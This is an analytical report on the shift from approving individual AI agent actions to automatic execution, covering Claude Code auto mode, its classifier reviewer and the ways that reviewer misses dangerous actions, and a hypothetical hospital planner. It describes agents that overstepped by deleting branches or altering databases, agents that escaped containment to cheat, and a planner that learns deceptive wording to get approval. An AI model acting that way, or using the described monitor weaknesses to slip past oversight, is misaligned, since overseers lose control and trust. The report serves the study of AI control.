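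Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a middle option between asking users to approve every action and not asking at all. The launch post, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, explained that users couldn't start a large task and walk away, because the agent kept stopping to ask for permission. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* added that users were accepting 93% of the prompts anyway. Anthropic also had reasons not to let the agent run unchecked. Within the company, one agent had misread an instruction and deleted remote code branches, and another had tried to alter the structure of a live database.

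The second post, in March, recommended auto mode mainly to people who were already skipping permission checks. For someone who carefully approved every action, Anthropic wrote, switching was "arguably a regression". Five months later it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, starting on 14 August. By then it was comparing auto mode with an average user clicking through prompts. Its experiment with hired testers suggested that such a user misses most dangerous commands. Anthropic had apparently concluded that few users reviewed every action carefully.

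Users who had set a different default could keep it, and Enterprise customers at first had to opt in, which gave their administrators time to consider the change. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps the following week, again on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic's documentation for recent versions of Claude Code lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. One exception is organisations that use the settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, whose sessions start in manual mode unless somebody chooses otherwise.

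Approval prompts now also let users turn off future prompts. When Claude Code asks about a single command, for example, the user can often answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode". Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing that the automated check uses. Under the break-even rule, subscribers therefore save the reviewer's time without paying directly for a replacement.

People exercise more control over plans than over individual steps, rejecting 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Approving a plan also takes less effort per action, because one decision can set off dozens of commands. But the first option for approving a plan usually starts auto mode, so the person who approves it may not see the individual steps. In coding, people have therefore moved from approving steps to approving plans or simply giving instructions, while software checks the steps.

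### Do programmers get more done in auto mode?

Anthropic reports that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). Anthropic doesn't explain how it made the comparison. If it compared auto mode's users with other programmers, much of the difference may have existed beforehand, because these customers had chosen auto mode. For example, enthusiastic programmers might already have been shipping ten changes a month while their colleagues shipped eight. If only the enthusiasts switched, auto mode's users would ship 25% more even if it had no effect.

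Programmers with many small, routine tasks may also be more willing to switch, and they would ship more changes in any mode. Counting changes ignores their size and quality, and an agent that divides one job into three requests will look more productive. Comparing the same people before and after 14 August would be more informative, since the new default moved many people into auto mode without their asking for it.

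Even a much smaller effect would be a strong incentive. If auto mode really raised output by 5%, an employer would gain at least $10,000 a year from a programmer who costs $200,000 a year and produces at least that much value. Few employers would give that up to keep a prompt that their staff approve 97% of the time.

### What experienced users do instead of approving

The best evidence on how people change as they get used to an agent comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which covers the months before auto mode existed. New users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between one human message and the next.

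Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions to supervising them. Someone who approves every command has little need to interrupt, since they can stop the agent by refusing the next one, but once they turn approval off, interrupting is the only way to stop it. This account is plausible and counts against the idea that experienced users simply stop paying attention, though the agents they supervise still execute actions automatically.

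Users' reasons for interrupting also suggest that preventing harm is only part of why they do it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In the largest group, 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, they stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases, users had enough help to go on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage, but the study includes no count of those that did.

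The study also can't show that experience causes people to delegate more. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time it appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from people who try the product twice and leave, and they may have been more willing to delegate from the start. The product also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the increase may have come from people finding a setting they had wanted all along, as Anthropic acknowledges.

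Experts also delegate more work per instruction. In Anthropic's later study of 400,000 coding sessions, each instruction led to about five actions when the user had novice-level knowledge of the task and 12 when the user was an expert. Experts may hand over more because they can specify the work and recognise a bad result. If so, their delegation is less worrying than it looks from the raw figures, though it would be more worrying if novices were copying them.

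Outside Claude Code, Anthropic could examine individual actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% of these actions appeared to involve a human in some way. Anthropic regards that figure as an upper limit because Claude, which classified the actions, tended to overestimate human involvement. People appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may be giving up step-by-step control on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot. However, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, and nearly half of all actions were in software engineering, where people can usually test the result and restore an earlier version.

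### Agents that shop and sign in

ChatGPT's shopping feature was originally a planning tool that suggested products, such as hiking boots, and linked to the shops that sold them. In September 2025, OpenAI added a button that let people buy some products without leaving the conversation (Fortune, 2025). This removed most of the work of acting on a recommendation. Users still had to confirm each step before the software acted, according to BGR's *You Can Now Shop On ChatGPT Using 'Instant Checkout'*.

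OpenAI went further in September 2026 with Dots, personal agents that keep working between conversations. They can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Users choose what a dot can do on its own and can pause it at any time, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*.

A dot can't yet spend money on its own through ChatGPT Wallet, the payment system that OpenAI launched in November. Before each purchase, the user reviews the items, the total and the payment card, then approves it with a check such as a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’*). Each approval also creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy, which could help settle a later dispute over what the customer ordered. OpenAI and the card companies therefore have some reason to keep requiring approval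 even if customers rarely catch a mistake.

OpenAI nonetheless expects customers to eventually hand over purchases entirely, within limits on things like spending or product category. A family could then let its dot spend £100 a week on groceries without asking. Like a programmer's standing permission, this could be sensible or far too broad.

Since 2 December 2026, a ChatGPT dot has been able to sign in to a website with a saved password once the user approves, and it stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies (Xcelcor, *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you*, 2026). If a family approves a login to a pharmacy, that one approval gives the dot access for everything it later does there. Whether it needs another approval before it cancels a grandmother's prescription depends on the dot's other checks and the family's rules.

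Dots also remove the human request that comes before approval. Karnofsky's planning tool started with a request, but in an interview with Sequoia Capital about an earlier agent, Isa Fulford of OpenAI said that future agents should do things for people without being asked. People may find it harder to judge a plan they didn't ask for, because they have no goal in mind to compare it with.

Other companies can still block AI agents. Constantin reports that United Airlines said it would stop them from booking tickets, and that Amazon prevents them from buying on its site. Connecting a planner to an action may take the user little work, but the economic argument tends to leave out that another company often controls the service the planner needs.

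### One model, two roles

Older writing on AI safety usually treated an oracle, which only answers questions, and an agent, which acts, as different machines. Today the same model can do both, often within an hour. In Claude Code's plan mode, the model reads files, explores the project and writes a plan, but the surrounding software normally blocks it from editing the code. When the user approves the plan, the software switches modes and the same model starts carrying out the plan in the same conversation.

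Anthropic's guide for developers describes how the software decides what happens to each action that the model proposes. Simplified, it looks like this:

```
action = model(conversation)

if blocked_by_rule(action):       refuse
elif mode == "bypass":            run(action)
elif allowed_by_rule(action):     run(action)
elif person_approves(action):     run(action)
else:                             refuse
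```

The first line is the same in every mode. If there are no standing rules and a person answers every request, the system only proposes actions. In bypass mode, it is an agent. In auto mode, a check by a second AI model largely replaces `person_approves`. Karnofsky and Tallinn argued about whether anyone would connect a planner to something that acts. In this system, the two are already connected, and a user can turn the connection on or off by pressing a key.

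Whether a model is an oracle or an agent now depends on how it is deployed at a given time. Anthropic similarly describes autonomy as emerging from the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the product's design.

The two roles overlap somewhat even with careful settings. In plan mode, the model can run commands to investigate the project, and when auto mode is available, the second model normally reviews those commands instead of the user. The system is therefore acting even while it prepares its advice, much as Karnofsky expected when he suggested letting a tool gather its own data. In auto mode, Claude Code also encourages the model to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the model asks the user fewer questions when it is uncertain.

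In July 2025, OpenAI combined deep research, which wrote reports, with Operator, which used websites, to make ChatGPT agent. A customer could then get advice and have the system act on it in the same product.

### Was it the cost of review?

This history supports the economic argument's first three premises fairly well. Turning approval off was easy, customers wanted the work done, and many found reviewing it a burden. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article written for Anthropic about three companies that use auto mode, is the best direct evidence about motives. It describes human oversight as a "bottleneck" once sessions last for hours or run in parallel, and reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default.

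Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released it. His prototype had a small model approve the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Zhou now often runs three or four sessions at once. He once started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and left him three pull requests, which would have been impossible if he had needed to approve each command. Anthropic chose customers like Zhou to promote its product, so their accounts don't show how common such experiences are, but his prototype is good evidence that the demand didn't come only from Anthropic.

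Better models are the obvious alternative explanation. People may have reviewed less because agents made fewer mistakes, and would otherwise have kept putting the same effort into review. Anthropic found some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code, about one in a thousand, grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, without the jumps one would expect if people had started delegating more as soon as each new model came out. But people may take weeks to notice that a model has improved, which would also produce a smooth curve. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout, so the trend applies to a small number of very ambitious uses.

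The economic argument already allows for better models, because review is less worth paying for when a planner makes fewer errors. It differs from the explanation based only on better models mainly in what it implies about a planner that stops improving. If cost matters on its own, people will keep removing reviews as they find cheaper ways to do without them, whereas they will stop if they were responding only to better models.

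Convenience is harder to separate from cost as a motive. Zhou told Vorwerck, "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time", which could be an economic judgement about his time or just irritation. One way to tell is to see which actions people still review before approving. Someone weighing costs should keep reviewing those where a mistake would be expensive, while someone who is only annoyed should stop reviewing altogether.

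Some users keep approval for risky actions, while others approve whole categories of commands. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, turns off auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and checks each action by hand. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health won't let the agent send messages to other people without approval, and Zhou reviews comments on colleagues' code before they go out. These exceptions are consistent with the break-even rule, as is OpenAI's separate approval for each purchase. But a rule that allows every Python command permits the deletion of a customer database as readily as a harmless calculation. The people who wrote such rules probably wanted the prompts to stop and didn't calculate much.

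The fourth premise, that competition forces people to drop review, has much less evidence. Peterffy's trading is the closest example, since a slower firm would have lost trades to a faster one. The engineers in Vorwerck's article talk about speed and tedium, and none mentions a rival that had stopped reviewing. Competition may matter more among the companies selling agents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has its own automatic review mode. A vendor whose product requires approval every 30 seconds would presumably lose customers to a vendor whose product doesn't.

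The record also omits most of the products that never moved from giving advice to acting. Most users of Google Maps, Karnofsky's original example, still drive themselves. The recorded cases show that people will let some planning tools carry out their own recommendations, and will do so quickly in programming, but they are weak evidence that the same will happen in hospitals.

Future usage figures may be even harder to interpret. Until August 2026, Claude Code users had to turn on automatic execution themselves, so its growing use was some evidence that people wanted it. It is now the default for new users, and most people keep default settings.

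## Can another AI take over the reviewing?

An owner who drops the human reviewer can have a second AI model review each action before it takes effect, within seconds and at any hour. Claude Code's auto mode works this way, and both Anthropic and outside researchers have measured how much it misses.

### Between the agent and the computer

In auto mode, the software first checks each action the agent proposes against fixed rules. These allow most actions that only read information and most edits to the project's files, which the programmer can inspect and reverse later. Nearly everything else goes to a second model, the classifier, which decides whether the action may run. According to Anthropic's documentation, the default classifier is Claude Sonnet 5, so the same company usually makes both the agent and its reviewer.

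The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's earlier actions, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation might lead it to approve something dangerous. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages because they could include hostile instructions. Withholding material can also remove information the classifier needs. For example, if a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks job 4127 from a list of everyone's jobs, the classifier can't tell whose job that is because it never receives the list.

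Anthropic aims the check at actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. These include wiping cloud storage, sending confidential data to an outside service and turning off security logs. The classifier also has to determine whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, doesn't authorise deleting the copies on a shared server.

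The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it blocks, the second reasons through the case and may overrule it. In tests that Anthropic published in March, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions by the company's staff, and adding the second cut that to 0.4%. But the second stage also let through some dangerous actions that the first had blocked, raising the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

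When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries to find a safer approach. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. Users can set limits in conversation, such as "don't deploy until I've looked at it", and the classifier enforces them. However, the software shortens long conversations and may drop the message that set the limit, so Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule.

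### How much does it catch?

Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands it had shown to its 1,053 hired testers. Auto mode blocked 89% of them, while the testers refused 13.6%:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| **Auto mode blocked** | 137 | 800 |
| **Auto mode allowed** | 6 | 110 |

Auto mode did equally well early and late in a session, while the testers got worse. The testers' lack of motivation may explain part of the gap, but it doesn't affect the 89% figure, which depends only on the classifier and how obvious the danger was.

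Anthropic's other comparison used real work sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged. All came from customers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model scored each session for how much harm the agent did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

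Nobody assigned these users to a mode at random, so the difference may come from the users and their work. Some programmers, such as Kunsman at Gusto, choose manual approval for live systems, where an agent can do more damage. The flagging could also create a difference. Suppose each mode had 10 seriously harmful sessions out of 10,000, but the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions. The rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Anthropic doesn't say how many sessions of each kind it flagged.

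Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks before and after Anthropic improved it, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had never received some of the attacks in the second round, so the improvement went beyond fixing known weaknesses. Anthropic warns that the 7% isn't the miss rate in ordinary use, because Apollo designed the attacks to make the classifier fail.

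The 17% miss rate on the 52 real cases is more relevant to ordinary mistakes, though the sample is small and dates from before these improvements. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so it leaves out harm that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent.

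### Rules that nobody wrote down

Short requests often leave out what the user would forbid. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and a similar agent, Qwen Code, on maintenance tasks with vague limits. One request was to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request didn't say so, and the agent tried to delete somebody else's. Across these tasks, the automated checks approved 54% of forbidden actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. None of the checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones.

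For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule the agent broke appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had found while working. A stronger reviewing model didn't help in Codex or Qwen Code, which isn't surprising, because it still has no access to a rule that only the user knows. When the researchers added the missing rules to the requests, the checks missed only 8% to 26% of the same actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with those rules included, none proposed a forbidden action.

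In *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), Ji, Li and colleagues had earlier tested auto mode with ambiguous requests. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that outside testing found a miss rate as high as 81% and that 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope.

Both tests deliberately used ambiguous requests, so they are a poor guide to how often auto mode fails on a typical day. They do show what an owner can lose by replacing the person who reads the plan. The family with the budgeting program needed no written rule to protect the grandmother's medicine. A language model could probably guess that rule too, but it can't guess which files belong to whom. Yang and colleagues didn't test human reviewers, who might have known the rule and still failed to notice the owner's name.

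### Permitted steps, forbidden result

Even if the user states every rule, a reviewer that checks each action separately can miss a violation spread over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. Sending the file still breaks the user's instruction, but a reviewer can see this only by connecting the request to the earlier copying.

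The proposed solution is software that tracks where data came from. When the agent makes a new file, the software records every source used, and any later file made from it inherits that record. Before an important action, the software shows the reviewer the user's original restriction and the combined effect of the agent's steps, in this case that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The reviewer can then approve or refuse that effect instead of judging the last step in isolation.

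Eighty volunteers tried four versions of the approval screen, each making 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. They approved 55% of the unsafe requests with a conventional prompt, 32.5% with the user's restriction and a full log of events in time order, and 24.2% with the consequence statement. Most of the improvement came from giving people the information. The further gain from organising it around the consequence could be chance, since the plausible range ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

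The consequence statement led to better decisions but raised the median time from 16 seconds with the conventional prompt to 33, so both `d` and `c` in the break-even rule went up. Volunteers using the statement also rejected harmless requests slightly more often. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved seven out of 30 unsafe requests, the same number as people using the log.

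Hossain and colleagues also let the software block actions without asking anyone. For one agent, the share of attacks that led to an unsafe effect fell from 43.3% to 5%, while the share of 120 harmless tasks it completed fell only from 86.7% to 83.3%. These results depend on a complete record of what the agent did. When part of the record was missing and the software blocked whatever it couldn't judge, the agent completed only 76.7% of harmless tasks.

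The consequences of a single command can also be hard to see. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files, but it follows instructions in another file, and in a badly written project those could delete all the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in an isolated environment. Caper gives the reviewing model a short report of the changes and restores the earlier state if the model rejects them.

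When Caper replaced auto mode's own check in Claude Code, with the same agent and the same reviewing model, harmful outcomes fell from 14.8% to 10% on a broad set of tasks. On tasks where an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote files, they fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. The higher figures show how much a reviewer can miss by reading only the command, but they don't measure auto mode as Anthropic sells it, because the reviewing model came from OpenAI.

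With Caper, a typical decision takes about three seconds and the reviewing costs about two cents per task, far less than paying a person for a minute. But Caper can't take back an email that has already left the isolated environment, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that harm divided among several innocent-looking commands might still get through. Many plans can't be rehearsed at all. For example, a health authority has no isolated copy of the city in which to test whether closing a hospital would lead to deaths.

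### Would the reviewer make the same mistakes?

Two models trained on similar data may have the same blind spots, so the reviewer may accept a mistake for the same reason the agent made it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that this would create false confidence, because the share of work that counts as verified could hold steady while the number of hidden errors grew.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models accept the same false statement. Let `p1` and `p2` be the share of false statements that each model accepts, and `r` the correlation between their errors:

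```
both accept = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1)) × √(p2 × (1 − p2))
```

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false statements. If their errors are independent, 1% of false statements get past both, so the second model catches 90% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, then 3.7% get past both, and the second model catches only 63%.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models using probes, which read a model's judgement from its internal activity. With one kind of probe, the average correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet choosing a reviewer from another family only reduced shared mistakes from 9.8% of false statements to 8.9%, and with another kind of probe they rose slightly. An owner would probably gain more from the most accurate reviewer than from an unrelated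 one.

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents that Claude had written. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have come from the outside model being a better reviewer rather than from using different models.

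The problem may also get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tend to make more similar mistakes. Other models may therefore be most likely to share the mistakes of the most capable agents, whose plans people would find hardest to check.

Defenders of automated review can reply that it only needs to do better than the person it replaces. Cat Wu of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, said that auto mode's risks are "far lower than the average human reviewer" for the main risks the company worries about. The experiment with 1,053 testers supports this for obvious dangers, but it doesn't test for shared blind spots, because the researchers planted the dangerous commands instead of using ones the agent had proposed. The 52 real cases are a better test, and the classifier caught 83% of them. Even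 if shared blind spots reduced that to 50%, it would still catch far more than the 13.6% the testers caught. The argument is much weaker when the classifier would replace an attentive reviewer who knows what the user wants.

Keeping an inattentive person as a second reviewer would add very little. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to catch. Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone.

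This makes the cost of human review harder to justify. In the earlier example, where 1% of recommendations were bad and each bad one cost $500, a reviewer as good as the testers prevented an average loss of 68 cents per review, and each review cost 50 cents. Working behind auto mode, the same reviewer would prevent an average loss of about three cents. Even a reviewer who caught 90% of what auto mode missed would prevent slightly less than the 50 cents the review costs.

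But if a bad recommendation cost $5,000, the careful reviewer would prevent almost $5 in losses per recommendation, and the inattentive one only 28 cents. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

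## What is left of the safety case for non-acting AI once its plans are carried out automatically?

The safety case for AI that only gives advice combines four claims: the system cannot affect the world directly, a person filters its plans, it has no motive to mislead that person, and there is time to reconsider before a plan causes damage. Automatic execution and rubber-stamp approval each invalidate some of these claims and barely affect others.

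### The planner that turns ambulances away

Suppose 35 hospitals share a planning tool whose goal is to cut emergency waiting times, measured from a patient's arrival to treatment. It makes a new plan for each hospital every five minutes, or about 10,000 plans a day. Most are sensible, such as moving a nurse to the front desk. But the option that scores best is to turn ambulances away, because patients who don't arrive aren't counted in the waiting times. This is edge instantiation, like the family budget that cut out the grandmother's medicine. The planner examines only a few dozen options each time, and these rarely include turning ambulances away, so only one plan in 10,000 is extreme.

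With no reviewers, one extreme plan gets through each day. If reviewers catch 90% of extreme plans, one gets through every ten days. If they catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's hired testers did, 0.86 get through each day. Over a year, reviewers this inattentive stop about 50 extreme plans and let through about 315.

| Claim | Under automatic execution | Under rubber-stamp approval |
|---|---|---|
| The planner cannot affect the world directly | False, because its plans control the ambulances | True, but somebody nearly always clicks "approve" |
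| A person filters its plans | False | Mostly false |
| It has no motive to mislead | As true as before, unless training rewards results | As true as before, unless training rewards approvals |
| There is time to reconsider | Only until the harm becomes irreversible | Yes, if staff carry out the plan by hand |

Rubber-stamp approval does keep one minor safeguard, because the system stops if nobody approves its plans. An approver who becomes worried can shut it down by doing nothing. On an ordinary day, though, the approver clicks and the ambulances are rerouted as the system recommended.

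How long people have to reconsider a plan depends less on who approves it than on who carries it out. If staff phone ambulance crews one by one, somebody will probably object after a few calls. Armstrong saw slow human execution as a safeguard for this reason. Software can redirect every crew within a second. A supervisor who notices a mistake ten minutes later may still get a crew to a patient with a broken wrist in time, but not to one whose heart has stopped.

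Only the claim about motive concerns the planner itself. Adding `execute` to the end of Karnofsky's program wouldn't give it a reason to deceive anyone. But the ambulance plan involves no deception. The planner found exactly what the hospitals had specified, and it would have described the plan accurately to anyone who asked.

Today's AI systems are also very different from the simple ranking program Karnofsky had in mind. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio described recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks, tried to avoid detection and coordinated towards goals nobody had specified. A planner built on similar models might have a motive to mislead even before anyone connects it to the ambulances.

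### When the planner learns from its results

Karnofsky's planner worked from a fixed body of data. Automatic execution produces a constant record of what each plan achieved, and its owner will be tempted to train the planner on it. If the hospitals reward the planner whenever measured waiting times fall, turning ambulances away earns the biggest reward, so training makes such plans more common. Suppose they rise from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000:

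| Reviewers | Extreme plans carried out before training on results | After |
|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% | One every ten days | 1 a day |
| Catch 13.6% | 0.86 a day | 8.6 a day |
| None | 1 a day | 10 a day |

The careful reviewers now let through as many extreme plans as the hospitals would previously have carried out with no reviewers at all.

Training on results can also create an incentive to mislead. A plan earns a reward only if it takes effect, so if people still approve the plans, training also favours whatever wording gets them approved. People will approve a plan described as "balance patient numbers across the region" more often than the same plan described as "turn ambulances away". The planner could learn to use the gentler description without anyone asking it to hide anything.

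*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between learning about results and being rewarded for them. The paper calls training "consequence-invariant" if it never selects a model for the effects its outputs have on the world. The hospitals could still record that waiting times fell and two patients died after a diversion, and train the next version on this evidence. The planner's predictions would improve, but training wouldn't make diversions more attractive.

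The hospitals could easily break Bengio and colleagues' rule by accident. If they try three versions of the planner for a month and keep the one with the shortest waiting times, they have selected a model for its consequences, which the rule forbids even when no training code changes. Businesses normally choose software this way, and automatic execution makes the comparison very easy. The economic pressure to remove the reviewer may therefore eventually give the planner an incentive to mislead as well.

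### When the report is the hard part

In 2012, Yudkowsky raised a different objection, which would apply even if review took no time or money. He thought the `report` function in Karnofsky's program was far from trivial, and that making it safe would raise many of the same problems as making an agent safe.

He gave the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer. If it recommends moving a pawn and the user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A useful report has to leave out nearly all of this, so the program needs a way to decide what makes a good explanation.

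Every obvious way of scoring explanations can go wrong. Suppose the hospital planner has to give managers accurate beliefs. To adapt an example Yudkowsky discussed, it could report that one emergency department is certain to close within a month. The staff read this and resign, and the department closes, which makes the report correct and ends waiting there. If the planner instead chooses explanations for their results, it may give a false one that persuades managers to adopt a high-scoring plan. If it chooses explanations that please managers, it will tend to reassure them. In each case the planner chooses words for their effect on people, so its report is a way of acting on the world.

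Yudkowsky's earlier essay on oracles, *Dreams of Friendliness*, asks whether an oracle would care about the consequences of its answers as its user does, and so warn the user if anything of value was at risk. A planner that could do this reliably would be unlikely to recommend turning ambulances away in the first place.

A plan can also be hard to understand even when it wasn't written to influence the reader. The ambulance plan might appear on page 30 as a rule that the hospital accepts ambulances only when fewer than 60% of its beds are full. A reviewer would have to know that 80% are full on most afternoons to see that the rule turns nearly everyone away. Paying for more review time might not raise the detection rate to 90%, because the reviewer could read every line and still miss the problem.

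Yudkowsky's objection is strongest against a program that searches for the most effective wording. The hospitals could avoid that search by requiring the same ten predictions with every plan, including how many ambulances each hospital will receive. A manager who sees that number fall from 120 a day to five doesn't need an explanation. But a fixed form covers only the consequences somebody thought to include, so it offers little protection against unfamiliar ones. Language models have made readable summaries much easier to produce since 2012, but they can still omit the rule about beds.

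### Previews, sealed rooms and short lists

For the hospitals, one of Bostrom's genies with a preview function would amount to a planning tool with an "execute" button. Such a tool is safe only if people read the preview and sometimes decide not to press the button, so its safety depends mostly on how they use it.

Katja Grace's notes in *Superintelligence 15* identify a problem similar to Yudkowsky's. The future is too complicated to describe in full, so the genie has to choose what to mention. If it fully understood that managers would object to turning ambulances away, it wouldn't plan to do it, and if it had no idea they would object, it would have no reason to mention this in the preview. Previews therefore help mainly when the system is unsure whether people would object. This may happen fairly often with language models, which are trained on plenty of complaints about hospitals refusing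 ambulances.

In the same chapter, Bostrom notes that oracles, genies and sovereigns could more or less imitate one another. An oracle whose answers people always follow can achieve much of what an agent can. The three differ mainly in how people try to control them, and their ranking by safety is less obvious than it seems.

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and finds that even this kind of AI presents considerable challenges. Some safeguards limit what the oracle can do, and others try to shape its motives. The limits depend heavily on how people use the oracle. A sealed computer with a single text channel offers little protection if another program reads the text and sends it to ambulances as orders. The paper concentrates on whether such controls could work and says much less about whether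 owners would keep them in place. Safeguards that successfully shaped the oracle's motives would still work when its plans are carried out automatically, but they are harder to build.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed two designs for this. They argued that most oracles would be motivated to gain control by manipulating users through their answers. One design removes that motive by scoring the oracle only on answers that nobody reads. Suppose the oracle forecasts a hospital's average waiting time each day. On a few randomly chosen days, the hospital seals the forecast until midnight, then scores it for accuracy. It never scores the forecasts that people read, so the oracle would gain nothing by forecasting a 14-hour wait on an ordinary day, even if that frightened patients away.

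This protection survives automatic execution if the software ignores the sealed forecasts too. However, it works much better for forecasts than for plans, because if the hospital seals a plan and never carries it out, it can't observe how well the plan would have worked.

The other design restricts how much information the oracle can give. The hospital could write 20 standard plans, check each one thoroughly, and let the oracle choose a number from 1 to 20. If none of the plans turns ambulances away, automatic execution can't do so either. This also avoids the reporting problem, because the staff already know what each plan contains. The oracle could still choose a plan at the wrong moment, such as one that sends nurses home just before a major accident. The larger drawback is that the oracle can never suggest a new plan, and people often want a powerful planner because it could.

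### Many services instead of one planner

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, suggested getting the benefits of very capable AI from many specialised services rather than one general agent. Each service does a limited task and then stops. In the hospitals, one service could forecast arrivals, another could draft plans, and a third could check them for harmful consequences. A manager would choose a plan, and another service would carry it out. None of these services would need to pursue a goal for the whole hospital.

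Dividing the work should make the reporting problem easier, because the service that drafts plans doesn't have to persuade the manager and a separate service assesses each draft. People can also test the forecasting service on last month's arrivals without understanding how the other services work.

But most of the safety comes from how people arrange the services. If the hospitals replace the manager with a program that selects the highest-scoring draft, the whole chain acts as an agent even though none of its parts is one. This is Tallinn's "master" program with several tools inside the loop instead of one. The service that checks for harm still protects only against harms it can detect, and it may miss the same harms as the service that drafted the plan.

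Drexler has written that his model anticipates a world in which dangerous superintelligent agents could emerge fairly easily, and perhaps unavoidably. The AI services he proposes would let people get much of what they want without building such agents, but they wouldn't prevent anyone from building one.

### An honest predictor

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as an alternative to the general-purpose agents that leading companies were building. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. To stop the system from influencing the events it predicts, users could ask it to predict events in an imagined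 world where it doesn't exist or has no effect.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the available ways to act. Scientist AI is designed to have a great deal of intelligence and very little of the other two. Connecting the hospital planner to the ambulances gives it affordances, and rewarding it for short waiting times makes it goal-directed. The hospitals could make this connection without changing the model.

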